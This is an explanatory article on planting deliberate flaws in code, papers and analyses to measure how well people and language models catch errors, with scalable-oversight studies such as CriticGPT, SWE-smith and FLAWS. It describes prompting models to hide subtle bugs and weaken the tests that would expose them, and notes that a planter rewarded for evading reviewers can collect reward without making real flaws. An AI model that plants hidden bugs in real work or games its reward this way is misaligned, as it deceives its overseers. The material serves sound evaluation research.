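# Planted Flaws Written by People and by Language Models, and How to Set Their Subtlety

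## What planted flaws are and what they measure

A *planted flaw* is an error that someone puts into a piece of work on purpose, keeping a record of where it is and what is wrong with it. The *planter* is the person or language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) that produces the flaw. The usual aim is to test a *reviewer*, the person, model or team whose ability to find errors is in question. Software engineers have planted bugs in programs since the 1970s to check whether their tests catch them. More recently, artificial intelligence researchers have used the method to measure how well people and language models can check work that a language model has written. Most of the measurements come from computer code, with a smaller number from research papers and data analyses, and a result from one of these fields is not yet evidence about another.

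A *natural error*, by contrast, is one that a person or model makes while trying to do the work correctly. Reviewers will meet natural errors in practice, but these errors are a problem for experimenters because nobody has a complete list of them.

### Why an oversight experiment needs a known answer

To score a reviewer, the experimenter has to know what flaws there were to find. That is easy for a page of arithmetic and very hard for a large program or a long proof. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how, as models improve, people lose the ability to verify a reference answer or judge a whole solution, which leaves ordinary tests without the answer key they depend on. A reader can often still check a specific allegation of error, such as a claim that one step in a fifty-page proof doesn't follow from the one before, even if no available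 reader could certify the whole proof. A confirmed error shows that the answer is wrong, but an answer may still be wrong even if no critic can find an error in it.

Planting a flaw lets an experimenter test a reviewer without knowing whether the whole work is correct. In a five-thousand-line program, for example, the experimenter only needs to know that line 212 was right before the change and is wrong after it, and can then check whether the reviewer's report identifies that error.

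Human specialists can also supply an answer key. In research on *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors, Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) proposed experiments on tasks at which specialists succeed but unaided people and current models fail. This requires specialists who can do the task and have the time. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), which applies the same design to software, already treats evaluating a complete system as costly, because reviewing a large codebase takes substantial expertise. Specialists also disagree. To test AI tools that review psychology papers, Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten papers rather than use human peer review as the standard, because its quality varies so widely.

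### One flaw from start to finish

A small experiment in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026) shows the parts of the design. Alexander started with a finished analysis of earthquake data, made up of scripts that download the records and fit a model, and a short paper on the results. The scripts ran and the work had scored well. He made seven copies and put one error into each. In one copy, he removed an adjustment for latitude from the model but kept the paper's sentence describing it. A usable record of that flaw must give the place (the script that fits the model), the change (the latitude term is gone) and the reason it is an error (the paper reports a model that nobody ran). He left an eighth copy, the *clean copy*, unchanged as a control. Seven language models then marked all eight copies against a rubric, three times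 each.

The clean copy averaged 95 per cent and the copy without the latitude term 90. The clean copy's value as a control is easiest to see in individual graders' marks. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 gave 82 per cent to both the clean copy and a copy whose headline result was false, so its mark for the flawed copy doesn't show that it noticed the flaw. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave the clean copy 92 and the latitude copy 77. Its repeated marks for the same submission typically differ by about 2 points, so the 15-point drop is probably a response to the flaw. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave both copies 98.

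Alexander reports marks, however, which are an indirect measure. The *catch rate* is the share of planted flaws that a reviewer identifies correctly, and computing it requires reading the reviewer's comments. "The paper reports a latitude adjustment, but the script has none" counts as a catch, while "The modelling section could be stronger" does not, even if the grader took off points for it. A correct verdict is not always a catch either. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) showed models pairs of machine-learning experiment designs, one original and one with a planted flaw, and asked which was sounder. They presented each pair in both orders. Where a model chose correctly in only one order, they compared its stated reasons with the record of the flaw. The more capable models had named the flaw in over 86 per cent of these cases, and the weaker Haiku 4.5 in about 76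 per cent. In the rest, the model had chosen correctly but identified the flaw only partially or not at all.

A *false alarm* is a reviewer's report of an error that is not there. A reviewer that complains about everything can catch many errors, so a catch rate can be misleading without a count of false alarms. Litvak's best system, GPT-5.5 set to high reasoning effort, caught 71 of the 100 errors and made 512 comments. The worst, a commercial tool, caught 30 and made 125 comments. Litvak did not measure how many of the other comments were mistaken, and he could not have done so from his records alone, because the original papers already had faults that nobody had listed.

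The clean copy solves part of this problem. If a reviewer complains of a missing latitude term in the copy that has one, the complaint is clearly a false alarm. If it complains of a poorly chosen sample in both copies, it may have found a natural error in the original, and an expert has to check. "Clean" therefore means that the copy lacks the planted flaw, though it may have others. Ebadian and colleagues allow for this in their definition, which doesn't require the original design to be perfect, only that the altered one be less sound in the respect that the planter changed.

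The control is essential when the reviewer gives only a verdict, "flawed" or "sound". A reviewer that answers "flawed" for 75 per cent of the altered pieces and 70 per cent of the clean ones has shown very little ability to tell them apart, although the 75 per cent looks respectable on its own.

### Subtlety, severity and repair

*Subtlety* is how hard a flaw is to find for a stated reviewer with stated time and tools. *Severity* is how much harm it does if nobody finds it. The two vary separately, but marks tend to reflect both. One of Alexander's errors made the download script generate random numbers while describing them as real earthquake records. The average mark fell from 95 to 14, and no other fault had a comparable effect. But the rubric gives zero to any project that uses invented data in its main paper, whereas a grader that notices a broken cross-reference can take off only a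 point or two out of 108. The small drops for the other six faults could mean that graders missed them or that they saw them and thought them minor.

The fabricated data also show why a statement about a flaw's subtlety needs to name the reviewer. Six of the seven graders gave the copy with those data zero all three times, while the seventh, Haiku 4.5, gave it 100 per cent.

Finding a flaw is a different task from repairing one. Many coding benchmarks tell a model that a bug exists, often through a description or a failing test, and measure the *solve rate*, the share of attempts that fix it. A bug can be easy to fix once somebody has pointed it out and still go unnoticed for years, so the solve rate does not reliably measure subtlety, although researchers sometimes use it as a stand-in. Reviewers ordinarily have neither a hint that a flaw exists nor the original version for comparison, and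 both can make flaws easier to find. When Ebadian and colleagues told two models that one design in each of 896 difficult pairs contained a flaw, accuracy rose, and naming the category of flaw brought the largest further gain. Models were also 4 to 19 percentage points less accurate when they had to score each proposal alone than when they compared the two side by side.

The flaws described so far are in finished products, where everything the reviewer needs is on the page. A flaw can also be in an *environment*, the set of files, tools and checks in which an AI agent works through a task over many steps. Another of Alexander's errors was a test script that reads the data and checks nothing. In a finished project, a reader can spot this as bad work. In an environment where an agent earns credit whenever the tests pass, the same script is a loophole, and its effect depends on the agent, which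 may never touch the script or may build its whole solution on it. The experimenter therefore has to record where the flaw is and what behaviour it makes possible, and specify whether the reviewer is reading the environment or the log of an agent's run through it.

### Where the errors come from

Experimenters can get test errors from five kinds of source. These sources differ in how much the experimenter can control and in how sure we can be that a recorded error is actually an error.

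Human experts can target a chosen weakness and explain what they did. Contractors did this for *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), when OpenAI paid them to insert bugs into ChatGPT's code. In *adversarial collection*, an experimenter can also ask planters for flaws that one particular reviewer misses, and check that the reviewer does miss them. Certainty about the flaws then depends on the planter's competence and on whoever checks the work.

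A language model with suitable instructions can plant flaws in bulk. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, used models to build 713 pairs of a machine-learning paper and an inserted error, and Ebadian and colleagues produced 1,858 pairs of designs, with a median edit of 2 per cent of the text. The experimenter controls the type of flaw through the instructions, but the model may make a change that does no damage. After several automatic checks, Ebadian and colleagues had people with graduate training in machine learning examine a sample, and estimated that 86 per cent of the items were valid. In most of the rejected cases, the validators agreed that the method had changed but thought the new version was a legitimate alternative, or a concern whose importance depended on details not given. Because some attempts fail, the cost of a planted flaw depends on the *yield*, the share of attempted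 flaws that pass the checks.

Training goes further than instruction by rewarding a model for flaws that meet a target, such as being found by a given reviewer about half the time. This should give the closest control over difficulty, but it also demands the most from the check for validity. An honest reviewer will not report a change that is not an error, so a model rewarded for getting past reviewers can earn the reward without planting any real flaws.

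Experimenters collect natural errors after people have found them. The SPOT collection, which Ebadian and colleagues contrast with planted flaws, draws on published papers with errata or retractions. Such errors are realistic by definition, and the evidence that they are errors is often strong. But the experimenter cannot choose their location, type or difficulty, and the collection leaves out errors that nobody has found.

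### Fixed rules and the competent programmer

The fifth and oldest source is a fixed rule that makes a small change to a program, such as replacing an "and" with an "or". The altered copy is called a *mutant*. Language models can now write mutants too. Jia and Harman's *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing* traces the idea to a 1971 student paper by Richard Lipton, and the start of the field to publications of the late 1970s, including DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward's *Hints on Test Data Selection* (1978). Error seeding, a related practice from the 1970s, used the share of planted bugs that testers found to estimate how many natural ones remained.

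In mutation testing the reviewer is a set of test inputs. The engineer runs the original and each mutant on the same inputs, and a mutant whose output differs anywhere is "killed". Some mutants can never die, because the change makes no difference to what the program computes. These *equivalent mutants* are planted changes that are not errors, and no algorithm can identify all of them. The test set's score leaves them out:

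mutation score = mutants killed ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

The mutation score is a catch rate that excludes invalid items from the denominator. For every killed mutant, the experimenter fully controls the change and has mechanical proof that it altered the program's behaviour.

The founders used the *competent programmer hypothesis* to explain why catching such small changes is informative about real bugs. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) state it in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* as the claim that a program by a competent programmer is either correct or "close" to a correct one. Suppose that a program P gives the right output on every test input, and that every close program that computes something different gives a different output from P on at least one of those inputs. By the hypothesis, P or some close program Q is correct. If Q is correct,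 it also gives the right output on every test input, so its outputs match P's. Q must then compute the same thing as P, so P is also correct.

There are too many close programs to try them all, so the method needs a second assumption, the *coupling effect*, which is that test inputs that expose all the simple errors will also expose most complex ones. Jia and Harman report an experiment on small programs in which inputs that killed all single-change mutants also killed over 99 per cent of those with two or three changes. This experiment compares planted errors only with other planted errors, so it doesn't show whether either kind resembles programmers' real mistakes. *mutation testing its days in the limelight are over* (2021), a critical blog post, calls that question a fundamental concern. The hypothesis does little to settle it, because even if programmers' mistakes are small changes,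 an arbitrary small change may not resemble a programmer's mistake. The hypothesis was also a claim about human programmers, so applying it to code written by a language model, or to the reasoning in a psychology paper, requires new evidence.

Anyone who runs such a test has to decide who or what will plant the flaws, how hard they should be for the reviewer to catch, and what the resulting catch rate shows. The last decision is the easiest to skip. Litvak's catch rate of 71 out of 100 measures how one system did on 100 particular errors, spread evenly over the categories of a checklist. He writes that it is unknown how those errors compare with the ones in real psychology papers.

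## Commissioning flaws from human experts

To get flaws made by people, an experimenter has to find planters who know the field, tell them what kinds of flaws to make, give them real work to alter and collect a written record of each flaw. Someone other than the planter should then judge whether reviewers found it. McAleese and colleagues describe most of this procedure in their paper on CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained in 2024 to review code. Newer models have long overtaken CriticGPT, but its developers' method of obtaining bugs is still a useful example, as are some older trials in which medical researchers planted errors in manuscripts.

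### Choosing planters and writing the brief

A planter needs to know enough to make a change that is actually wrong and to guess what a competent reviewer would check first. OpenAI drew both its planters and its human reviewers from contractors who already produced training data for ChatGPT. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python. Using one pool for both jobs keeps planters and reviewers at roughly the same skill level on average, but not on every task, since a planter may put a bug in code for a library that the reviewer has never used.

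It is sensible to specify severity and subtlety separately in the brief, because a planter told only to make a flaw hard to find can comply with a trivial slip. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) did this for an earlier OpenAI project, described in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They asked contractors to write misleading summaries of stories and of encyclopedia and news articles, each answering a question about one aspect of the text. The flaws had to be severe, and the answers had to be clearly wrong but take a reader a long time to recognise as wrong. The researchers also encouraged variety. A planter could contradict something that the text only implied or mentioned in an obscure place, or could leave out an important detail that readers easily overlook.

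In medical research, a brief can start from a reporting guideline, which lists what a paper on a given type of study has to state. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* (2017) describes a trial that taught peer review to junior doctors using five altered papers from the journal *Neurology*. The organisers put ten errors into each paper to match a fixed curriculum in statistics and research methods, creating them by breaking guidelines such as CONSORT, which covers randomised trials. They also asked the papers' authors for permission. Following a curriculum spreads the errors over many topics and keeps planters from repeating a favourite mistake. But a reviewer who works through the same guideline may do better on these errors than on others that no guideline mentions.

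### Editing the work and recording the flaw

OpenAI's contractors started from answers that ChatGPT had given to real coding requests. The researchers selected answers in which at least half the lines were Python and kept only the largest block of code from each. A contractor edited the code to introduce a subtle bug, then described the bug as if they had caught it in a code review.

Suppose a function should open only files inside a folder called /safedir, and the correct version compares whole folder names. A planter could change it to check only whether the file's path begins with "/safedir". The record might read, "This check also accepts /safedir-old/passwords.txt, because the path only has to begin with /safedir." McAleese and colleagues print a ChatGPT answer with this mistake, which ChatGPT made on its own.

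A record in this form is easy to compare with a review, and it gives the experimenter an example of what a good review would say. Writing the record also helps check the flaw, since a planter who cannot explain to a colleague why the new line is wrong may not have planted an error.

The researchers then gave the contractors access to a language model critic and asked them to verify that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. This rule excluded only bugs that the critic caught every time, and OpenAI did not strictly enforce it. McAleese and colleagues nevertheless write that adversarial collection "noticeably increased the subtlety" of the bugs, both for the critics and for the research team. This is their impression, not a measured comparison of bugs collected with and without the check. The effect is plausible, because a contractor who sees the critic catch a bug learns something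 about what to try next.

Flaws collected adversarially are also tailored to a particular critic. OpenAI replaced the critic twice during the months of collection, so contractors wrote many of the bugs to fool ChatGPT and many others to fool an early CriticGPT. An experimenter who also changes critics should record which one each planter worked against, because a flaw that one model often misses may be easy for its successor to catch.

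Adding a flaw to existing work provides a much better clean copy than writing flawed work from scratch, because the edit leaves the rest of the original unchanged. In the summary project, the contractor who wrote a misleading answer had also written an honest answer to the same question. Using the same author keeps the style roughly constant, but the two answers can still differ in many ways besides the flaw.

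If the original is public, a reviewer may recognise it and look up the correct version. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) disguised the authors, titles and locations of three published trial reports before inserting errors. The organisers of the *Neurology* exercise chose papers from 2004 to 2007, which the junior doctors were unlikely to have read during their training. Neither precaution would help much with a language model trained on the original paper.

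### Keeping planters away from the scoring

People who plant flaws are biased judges of reviews. While collecting training data for CriticGPT, OpenAI had each contractor plant a bug and then rank four reviews of the altered code, three written by models and one consisting of the contractor's own description of the bug. Contractors typically rated their own reviews higher than independent raters did, though they occasionally judged a model's review more helpful or more complete. For the evaluation, McAleese and colleagues made sure that contractors never rated their own reviews.

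A planter can also bias the results when judging other people's reviews. Saunders and colleagues asked the writers of the misleading summaries to decide whether other contractors had found the intended flaw. The writer knows the flaw best, but may give credit for a vague remark that happens to touch on it, or refuse credit for a correct one in unexpected words. Schroter and colleagues report that in the medical trial, two researchers independently counted the major errors each review reported, without knowing who had written it or which training the writer had received. This is safer, and it requires a record that someone other than the planter can apply. OpenAI also had a more experienced contractor check a random selection of each rater's work, a median of 14 per cent.

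### What the recorded flaw makes possible

The summary project shows why the record is worth the effort. Saunders and colleagues tested whether criticisms written by a model help people find faults. They gave some contractors a summary alone and others the same summary with eight of these criticisms, and the second group reported more faults. On an ordinary summary, the researchers could not tell whether the extra faults were real or the contractors had accepted bad suggestions.

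Each misleading summary contained a known flaw. Contractors working alone found it 27 per cent of the time, and those given the model's criticisms found it 45 per cent of the time, each with a margin of 5 points. The planters judged whether the flaw had been found, so both figures may be somewhat too high or too low. If they were equally strict with both groups, the 18-point gap is more reliable than either figure alone. The planters also judged whether the contractors' other criticisms were valid. They accepted 73 per cent from unaided contractors and 71 per cent from those with help, so the help had not made people noticeably more credulous.

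For CriticGPT, the main benefit of planting bugs was that raters agreed with each other more. McAleese and colleagues had raters score each review from 1 to 7 on several attributes, including whether it pointed out a particular bug whose description the rater could see, whether it missed any serious problem, whether it contained a trivial complaint and how good it was overall. Raters agreed much more about the particular bug than about the other attributes. When two raters each chose the better review from the same pair, they often disagreed if the code was an ordinary answer that had received a low rating. They agreed significantly more often if the code had a planted bug with a description.

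The second comparison changes both the code and the information given to the rater, so some of the improvement may come from the planted bugs being more clear-cut. The first does not have this problem, because raters answered all the questions about the same reviews of the same altered code. A question about one stated bug leaves less room for taste than an overall rating, which mixes accuracy with tone, length and the rater's own view of which faults matter.

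Agreement between raters was important to OpenAI because the ratings were training data. The researchers trained a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict how people would rank reviews, then trained CriticGPT to write reviews that the reward model scored highly. If raters contradict each other, the reward model has little to learn from. McAleese and colleagues tested the value of the planted bugs by training other critics only on rankings of reviews of unaltered code. These critics did far worse on both planted bugs and bugs that ChatGPT had produced itself.

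The researchers suspect that disagreement among raters was the cause, but their reasons for planting bugs suggest another explanation. Many of ChatGPT's ordinary answers have no serious fault, so reviews of them offer few examples of one reviewer catching something important that another misses. Leaving out the planted bugs removed both the serious faults and the descriptions, so the experiment cannot show which loss did more harm. The scores also came from GPT-4 imitating the human raters, and the paper includes no human ratings of these critics.

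Medical editors have some evidence that a general rating cannot replace a record of specific errors. At *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, editors rate each review on a five-point scale. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites a correlation of 0.53 between such ratings and a reviewer's ability to detect deliberate errors in a test manuscript. Squared, this means that each measure accounts for about 28 per cent of the variation in the other. The ratings are therefore a rough guide to who finds errors, though editors may have good reasons to value other things in a review.

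### Errors planted in medical manuscripts

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, was about to publish, inserted eight errors and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. They were testing whether reviewers do better when they don't know who wrote the paper, or when they have to sign their reports. Neither made any difference to the number of errors found, which was low in every group. Of the 221 people who sent back a report, 16 per cent found no errors, and the median was two. Nobody found more than five, a result that *The Peer Review Process*, a review article from 2024, calls striking.

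In *What errors do peer reviewers detect?*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) report how 607 *BMJ* reviewers did in a later trial on three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. Some reviewers attended a face-to-face course, some received a package to study at home and the rest had no training. On the first paper, which everyone reviewed before any training, they found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors (29 per cent). The averages for the other two papers were 2.71 (30 per cent) and 3.0 (33 per cent).

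The later papers may have had easier errors, so the slight rise alone is not evidence of learning. For this reason, an experiment that uses different flaws before and after a treatment needs an untreated group. Here, the comparison between groups showed that training had only small effects. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, later examined ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection. The number of errors found varied far more between individual reviewers than between the three averages. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article critical of peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper, against a mean of 2.58.

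Such totals can underestimate what reviewers can find. A reviewer who had unknowingly taken part in the eight-error experiment described his report in a letter to Times Higher Education. He had told the journal that the paper had several fatal flaws and would probably never be publishable. He listed three of them and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller account. The scoring treated each report as a full list of errors, so his can have scored no more than three, even though it gave an editor everything needed for a decision.

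Stopping early cannot be the whole explanation. In the training trial, reviewers who did not recommend rejection had less reason to stop early, yet they found fewer errors than those who did recommend it. The planted error reviewers noticed most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60 per cent of those who recommended rejection identified it, against fewer than 40 per cent of the others. Many reviewers evidently missed a serious problem and thought the paper might be publishable.

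An experimenter can remove some of the doubt by asking reviewers to list every fault they see, or by planting only one error in each copy, as Alexander did with the earthquake analysis. Planting many errors in one manuscript yields more data from each reviewer, which helps when reviewers are scarce. But the errors are then no longer independent tests, because a reviewer who finds one glaring fault may stop there or become suspicious of everything else. Clear instructions do not guarantee thoroughness either. Saunders and colleagues set no time limit and told their contractors to take enough time to cover all possible criticisms in at least nine cases out of ten, but those working alone still missed most of the intended flaws.

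### How human planting goes wrong

Planters tend to put errors in the parts they know best. *BugGen* (Jasper, Luu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of language models that plants bugs in chip designs, and gives this tendency as a reason not to rely on engineers. It says that engineers disproportionately choose familiar parts of a design, where existing checks are already concentrated. If so, a test suite will catch a larger share of the planted bugs than it would of bugs elsewhere. The claim about engineers comes from earlier work, and it supports the paper's case for its own automated system. It applies to hardware engineers, but the same habit is worth looking for in other fields, because planters can most easily make a convincing error in the part they understand best.

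People who plant flaws favour certain types of error as well as certain places. Collecting old bugs from earlier projects does not fix this, according to Jasper and colleagues, because these over-represent failures that engineers already know about. An uneven collection can also affect a reviewer trained on it, as the results for CriticGPT show. Relative to ChatGPT, the version that OpenAI trained without an additional search step did better on planted bugs than on bugs from ordinary ChatGPT answers. McAleese and colleagues report that it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the bugs the contractors planted.

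The remedy is for the experimenter to make some of these choices by assigning the location and type of error, much as the *Neurology* curriculum assigned topics, and to keep a running count of what planters have already used. This also helps reduce repetition, since a planter who has to get bugs past a critic has good reason to reuse a trick that worked, especially late in a long session. Jasper and colleagues call manual insertion tedious because an engineer has to run the full set of tests after each bug and often has to try again. Comparing each planter's first and last flaws would show whether fatigue had made the flaws cruder or more alike.

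Reviewers can also miss a flaw because they lack the knowledge needed to spot it. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers did, even though the contractors had aimed for bugs that a model sometimes misses. McAleese and colleagues read the human reviews to find out why. They thought the most important reason was that people working without a model's help wrote shorter reviews with fewer comments. The next most important was missing knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, followed by the difficulty of some bugs.

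Whether missing knowledge spoils the measurement depends on what the experimenter wants to know. Reviewers' ignorance of a library affects how well they would protect a real project, so it belongs in a measurement of that, but a bug they could not have recognised with any amount of care is useless for measuring how carefully they read. The experimenter can check for this by showing a draft flaw and its record to someone from the reviewers' pool who will not take part in the test. If that person cannot confirm the error with the tools that reviewers will have, the flaw tests specialist knowledge and the experimenter should label it accordingly.

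Published figures for how long it takes a person to plant a flaw are hard to compare. Jasper and colleagues write that their system produces 17.7 validated bugs an hour, over five times faster than typical insertion by experts. This implies that an expert inserts fewer than about 3.5 bugs an hour, or spends at least 17 minutes on each, in a field where checking a single bug can require a slow simulation. The contractors who wrote misleading summaries were paid by the hour, so the price per flaw can't be calculated without knowing how long each one took. McAleese and colleagues report a median of about fifty minutes per example, but contractors spent that time writing a review, not planting a bug.

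## Prompting a language model to produce flaws

An experimenter can also get flaws from a language model without training it further, by giving it correct work and instructions. The most direct method is to tell the model to insert an error. The experimenter can also have the model rewrite part of the work from a description and keep the versions that come out wrong, or have it undo a past correction. Another method is to give the model a normal task, such as adding a feature to a program, and keep the cases where it accidentally breaks something.

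Two papers from 2025 used these methods on the same 128 open-source Python projects. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) prompted models, mainly OpenAI's o3-mini, for errors, rewrites and reversals. *BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) prompted Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for errors and new features, running it as an agent that could open files, edit them and run commands. Both groups wanted practice material for AI systems that repair bugs, so they accepted a change as a bug if it made at least one existing test fail. They then gave the repairing system a written description of the problem. Neither group measured how often a reviewer would notice the bugs without being told about them.

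### Five ways to damage one function

Suppose that a program for splitting restaurant bills contains this function:

```python
def split_bill(total, people):
    """Divide a bill, in pence, as evenly as possible."""
    if people == 0:
        return []
    share, left_over = divmod(total, people)
    return [share + 1 if i < left_over else share
            for i in range(people)]
```

For a bill of £10.00 split among three people, the program returns 334, 333 and 333 pence. One of its tests checks that the shares add up to the bill.

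Yang and colleagues call their direct request *LM Modify*. They show the model one function and tell it to introduce a logical bug that will break existing tests. Each request includes three suggestions, drawn at random from a list of nine, such as shifting a loop boundary by one or mishandling an empty input. The model has to make the bug subtle, keep the function's name and inputs, and avoid mistakes that stop the program from running. It returns an explanation followed by the altered code. In the example, it might change `<` to `<=`, so that one person too many pays the extra penny and the shares come to 1,001 pence.

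*LM Rewrite* deletes the body of the function, shows the model the rest of the file and asks it to supply the missing code, without mentioning a bug. The model might charge each person `round(total / people)`, which is 333 pence, and leave the total a penny short. This is technically a natural error, but the experimenter knows which function it is in and has a working version for comparison.

Some rewrites fail because the description has a gap, not because the model made a mistake. The description above doesn't specify what should happen when there are no people. A rewritten function that reports an error in that case is sensible, but it will fail a test that expects an empty list. A reviewer who sees only the function and its description would be right not to flag this.

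*PR Mirror* takes its flaws from a project's past pull requests, which are sets of changes that developers propose to the project. Suppose a developer added the check for zero people last year, after the program crashed on an empty table. The model removes the check, so the program crashes on empty tables again.

Version control software can reverse an old change, but Yang and colleagues found that this failed on most pull requests. When they examined 100 pull requests from one project, most of the changes were still present, but many of the affected lines had moved. So they give the model the record of the change and the current version of each file, and ask it to rewrite the file with the change undone. To test the method, they tried to recreate 100 bugs in the web framework Django from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems with known fixes. They recreated 92, of which 84 broke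 exactly the same tests as the originals. The other eight broke only some of those tests, because the project had since removed the rest.

A flaw from PR Mirror is arguably more realistic than an invented one, since the faulty code was once part of the project. However, Yang and colleagues collected all pull requests that changed Python files, and a pull request may add a feature rather than fix a mistake. Undoing that kind of pull request just removes the feature, which a reviewer has no reason to report as an error. A review test should therefore use only pull requests that fixed something.

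Sonwane and colleagues' direct request, *BugInstruct*, gives the agent the whole project instead of one function. They ask for a bug that careful reading cannot reveal and whose effects appear far from its cause. They suggest several techniques, most of which make one part of the program alter data that another part is still using. In the example, the agent could make the function store each answer and return the same list for every identical bill. If the code for tips then adds a pound to one person's share, it changes the stored list, so the next party of three with a £10 bill starts with that tip already charged.

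This prompt suits debugging exercises, where the person or system looking for the bug can run the program and inspect it at each step. It is a poor choice for testing people who only read code, because it asks for flaws that they should not be able to find. An experimenter who borrows the prompt for such a test should first change that requirement, whether or not the agent can meet it.

In *FeatAdd*, Sonwane and colleagues ask the same agent to think of a new feature and build it while keeping everything else working. They then run the tests and keep the result if any test fails. If all the tests pass, they ask the agent to continue changing the code. In the example, the agent might add support for other currencies and make the function return pounds instead of pence. The code that prints receipts still divides by 100, so a share of £3.34 appears as 3p. A receipt test then fails even though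 the agent never edited the receipt code.

Like LM Rewrite, FeatAdd produces natural errors, with the advantage that they arise the way many real bugs do. But nobody has recorded exactly what is wrong. The changes added a net 416 lines on average, and the failing test shows a symptom that may be far from the mistake. Before using such a bug to test a reviewer, someone has to find the faulty lines and record what is wrong with them, which a deliberate planter would already have done.

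FeatAdd also depends on the agent making mistakes. Sonwane and colleagues point out that it may become less effective if models stop breaking things when they add features, and Claude Sonnet 4 already has much stronger successors. They suggest generating bugs with the weaker model they are trying to train. This would keep producing bugs, but a weak model's accidental bugs may differ from the errors in a strong model's code.

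### What a plain request tends to produce

A model that is simply asked for a bug often produces a trivial one. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared three sets of instructions for planting bugs in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*. They trained one model to both plant and repair bugs using *reinforcement learning*, which rewards successful attempts.

All the prompts required the model to find working tests, change at least a set number of files and confirm that some tests then failed. The model also had to delete or weaken some of the tests that would expose the bug, so that running the tests later would not reveal all of it. The direct prompt added almost nothing about the bug itself. Wei and colleagues report that it tended to produce superficial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0.

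The second approach was to prompt the model to remove whole files or large pieces of code while keeping the project runnable. The third was to choose at random between that prompt and one based on the project's history. The history prompt has the model search past changes for words such as "fix" and "crash" and restore the faulty code that those changes replaced. The model then makes small repairs, for example where a function has been renamed, so that the program fails because of the old bug rather than a mismatch between old and new code.

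After training, Wei and colleagues tested each version of the model on 1,231 real repair tasks. The direct prompt gave the worst results, removal did better, and the mixture of removal and history did best. They call the differences "subtle but meaningful".

This ranking is about which bugs make good practice for a repairer. It may not hold for testing a reviewer, because a missing file is hard to rebuild but easy to notice. Wei and colleagues also write that removing code produces less natural bugs than those in public projects, where whole parts are not usually missing. Restoring an old bug avoids both problems, so it looks more useful for testing reviewers, though their experiment did not include any review tests.

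Their planter was also being trained while it produced the bugs, which may have encouraged its shift towards one-line changes. But Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern with a planter they had not trained. The median LM Modify bug changed 3 lines, compared with 14 for PR Mirror and 24 for LM Rewrite. They too trained models on successful repairs of each kind of bug, using the same number of examples. The model trained on LM Modify repairs solved 5.7 per cent of the test tasks, compared with 8.8 per cent for LM Rewrite and 9.2 per cent for PR Mirror. Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.5 points or slightly more.

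The model probably makes small edits because the smallest change that breaks a test already satisfies the request. Some of the suggestions in LM Modify, such as replacing one comparison sign with another, also encourage small edits. A small edit can still be hard to spot, such as a change from `<` to `<=`. The more serious problem for a review test is that a collection of such edits covers only a narrow range of mistakes.

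More detailed instructions can move the planter away from one-line changes, but they may narrow the range of flaws in another way. Most BugInstruct bugs involved stored or shared data, as the prompt had suggested. Drawing different suggestions for each request, as LM Modify does, should help, but the flaws can still vary only within the experimenter's list.

### Giving the planter a fixed list of error types

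A language model can label each flaw by type as it plants it, so that the experimenter can compare how well reviewers find each type. *Tricky²* (Granger, Khati and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5 and a smaller open model, OpenAI-oss-20b, a list of five error types: input and output, variables and data, logic and conditions, loops, and functions. Each model had to insert exactly one new bug of a listed type, leave existing bugs alone and add no comments. It returned the altered program with the bug's type and its position, counted in characters.

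The programs came from programming contests and were written in C++, Python and Java. Of these, 3,043 contained the contestants' own mistakes and 1,361 were corrected versions. Each model inserted a bug into every program, using one request per program, which gave 8,808 altered programs. Granger and colleagues planted bugs in faulty programs as well as correct ones because they wanted to study how human and machine errors interact. The corrected programs are the better starting point for testing a reviewer, because a reviewer given a faulty program may report the contestant's mistake and miss the planted one.

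Granger and colleagues did not tell the models how many bugs of each type to make, so the models determined the mixture. An experimenter who wants equal numbers of each type can name one type in each request. The experimenter can also find a bug's exact lines by running a file comparison on the original and altered programs. This is safer than asking the model for the position, because studies cited in *FLAWS* found that language models are unreliable at giving the numerical position of a passage.

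### Attacking a paper's own claims

A fixed list of flaw types is harder to write for research papers, because the possible mistakes depend on what each paper argues. *FLAWS* starts from each paper's claims instead. It used 623 machine-learning papers accepted at a 2025 conference and had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each list the main claims that evidence could prove false. For each claim, the same model then had to alter the paper to undermine it.

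In early trials, the models sometimes produced superficial or stylistic mistakes, so the researchers wrote a much more demanding prompt. It requires a conceptual error that resembles a genuine mistake by the paper's authors, can be detected from the text alone but only with expertise, and does not simply contradict the next sentence. The model may change several passages to keep the paper consistent, and it returns the original wording, the new wording and an explanation of the error.

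One of the papers is about reviewers who secretly arrange to review each other's work. Conferences assign papers partly by how closely each paper's text matches a reviewer's expertise, and partly by which papers the reviewer has bid for. If T is the text match, from 0 to 1, and b is 1 for a bid and 0 otherwise, Gemini made this change to the score:

original score = ½ × T × 2ᵇ

altered score = ½ × T + 0.1 × b

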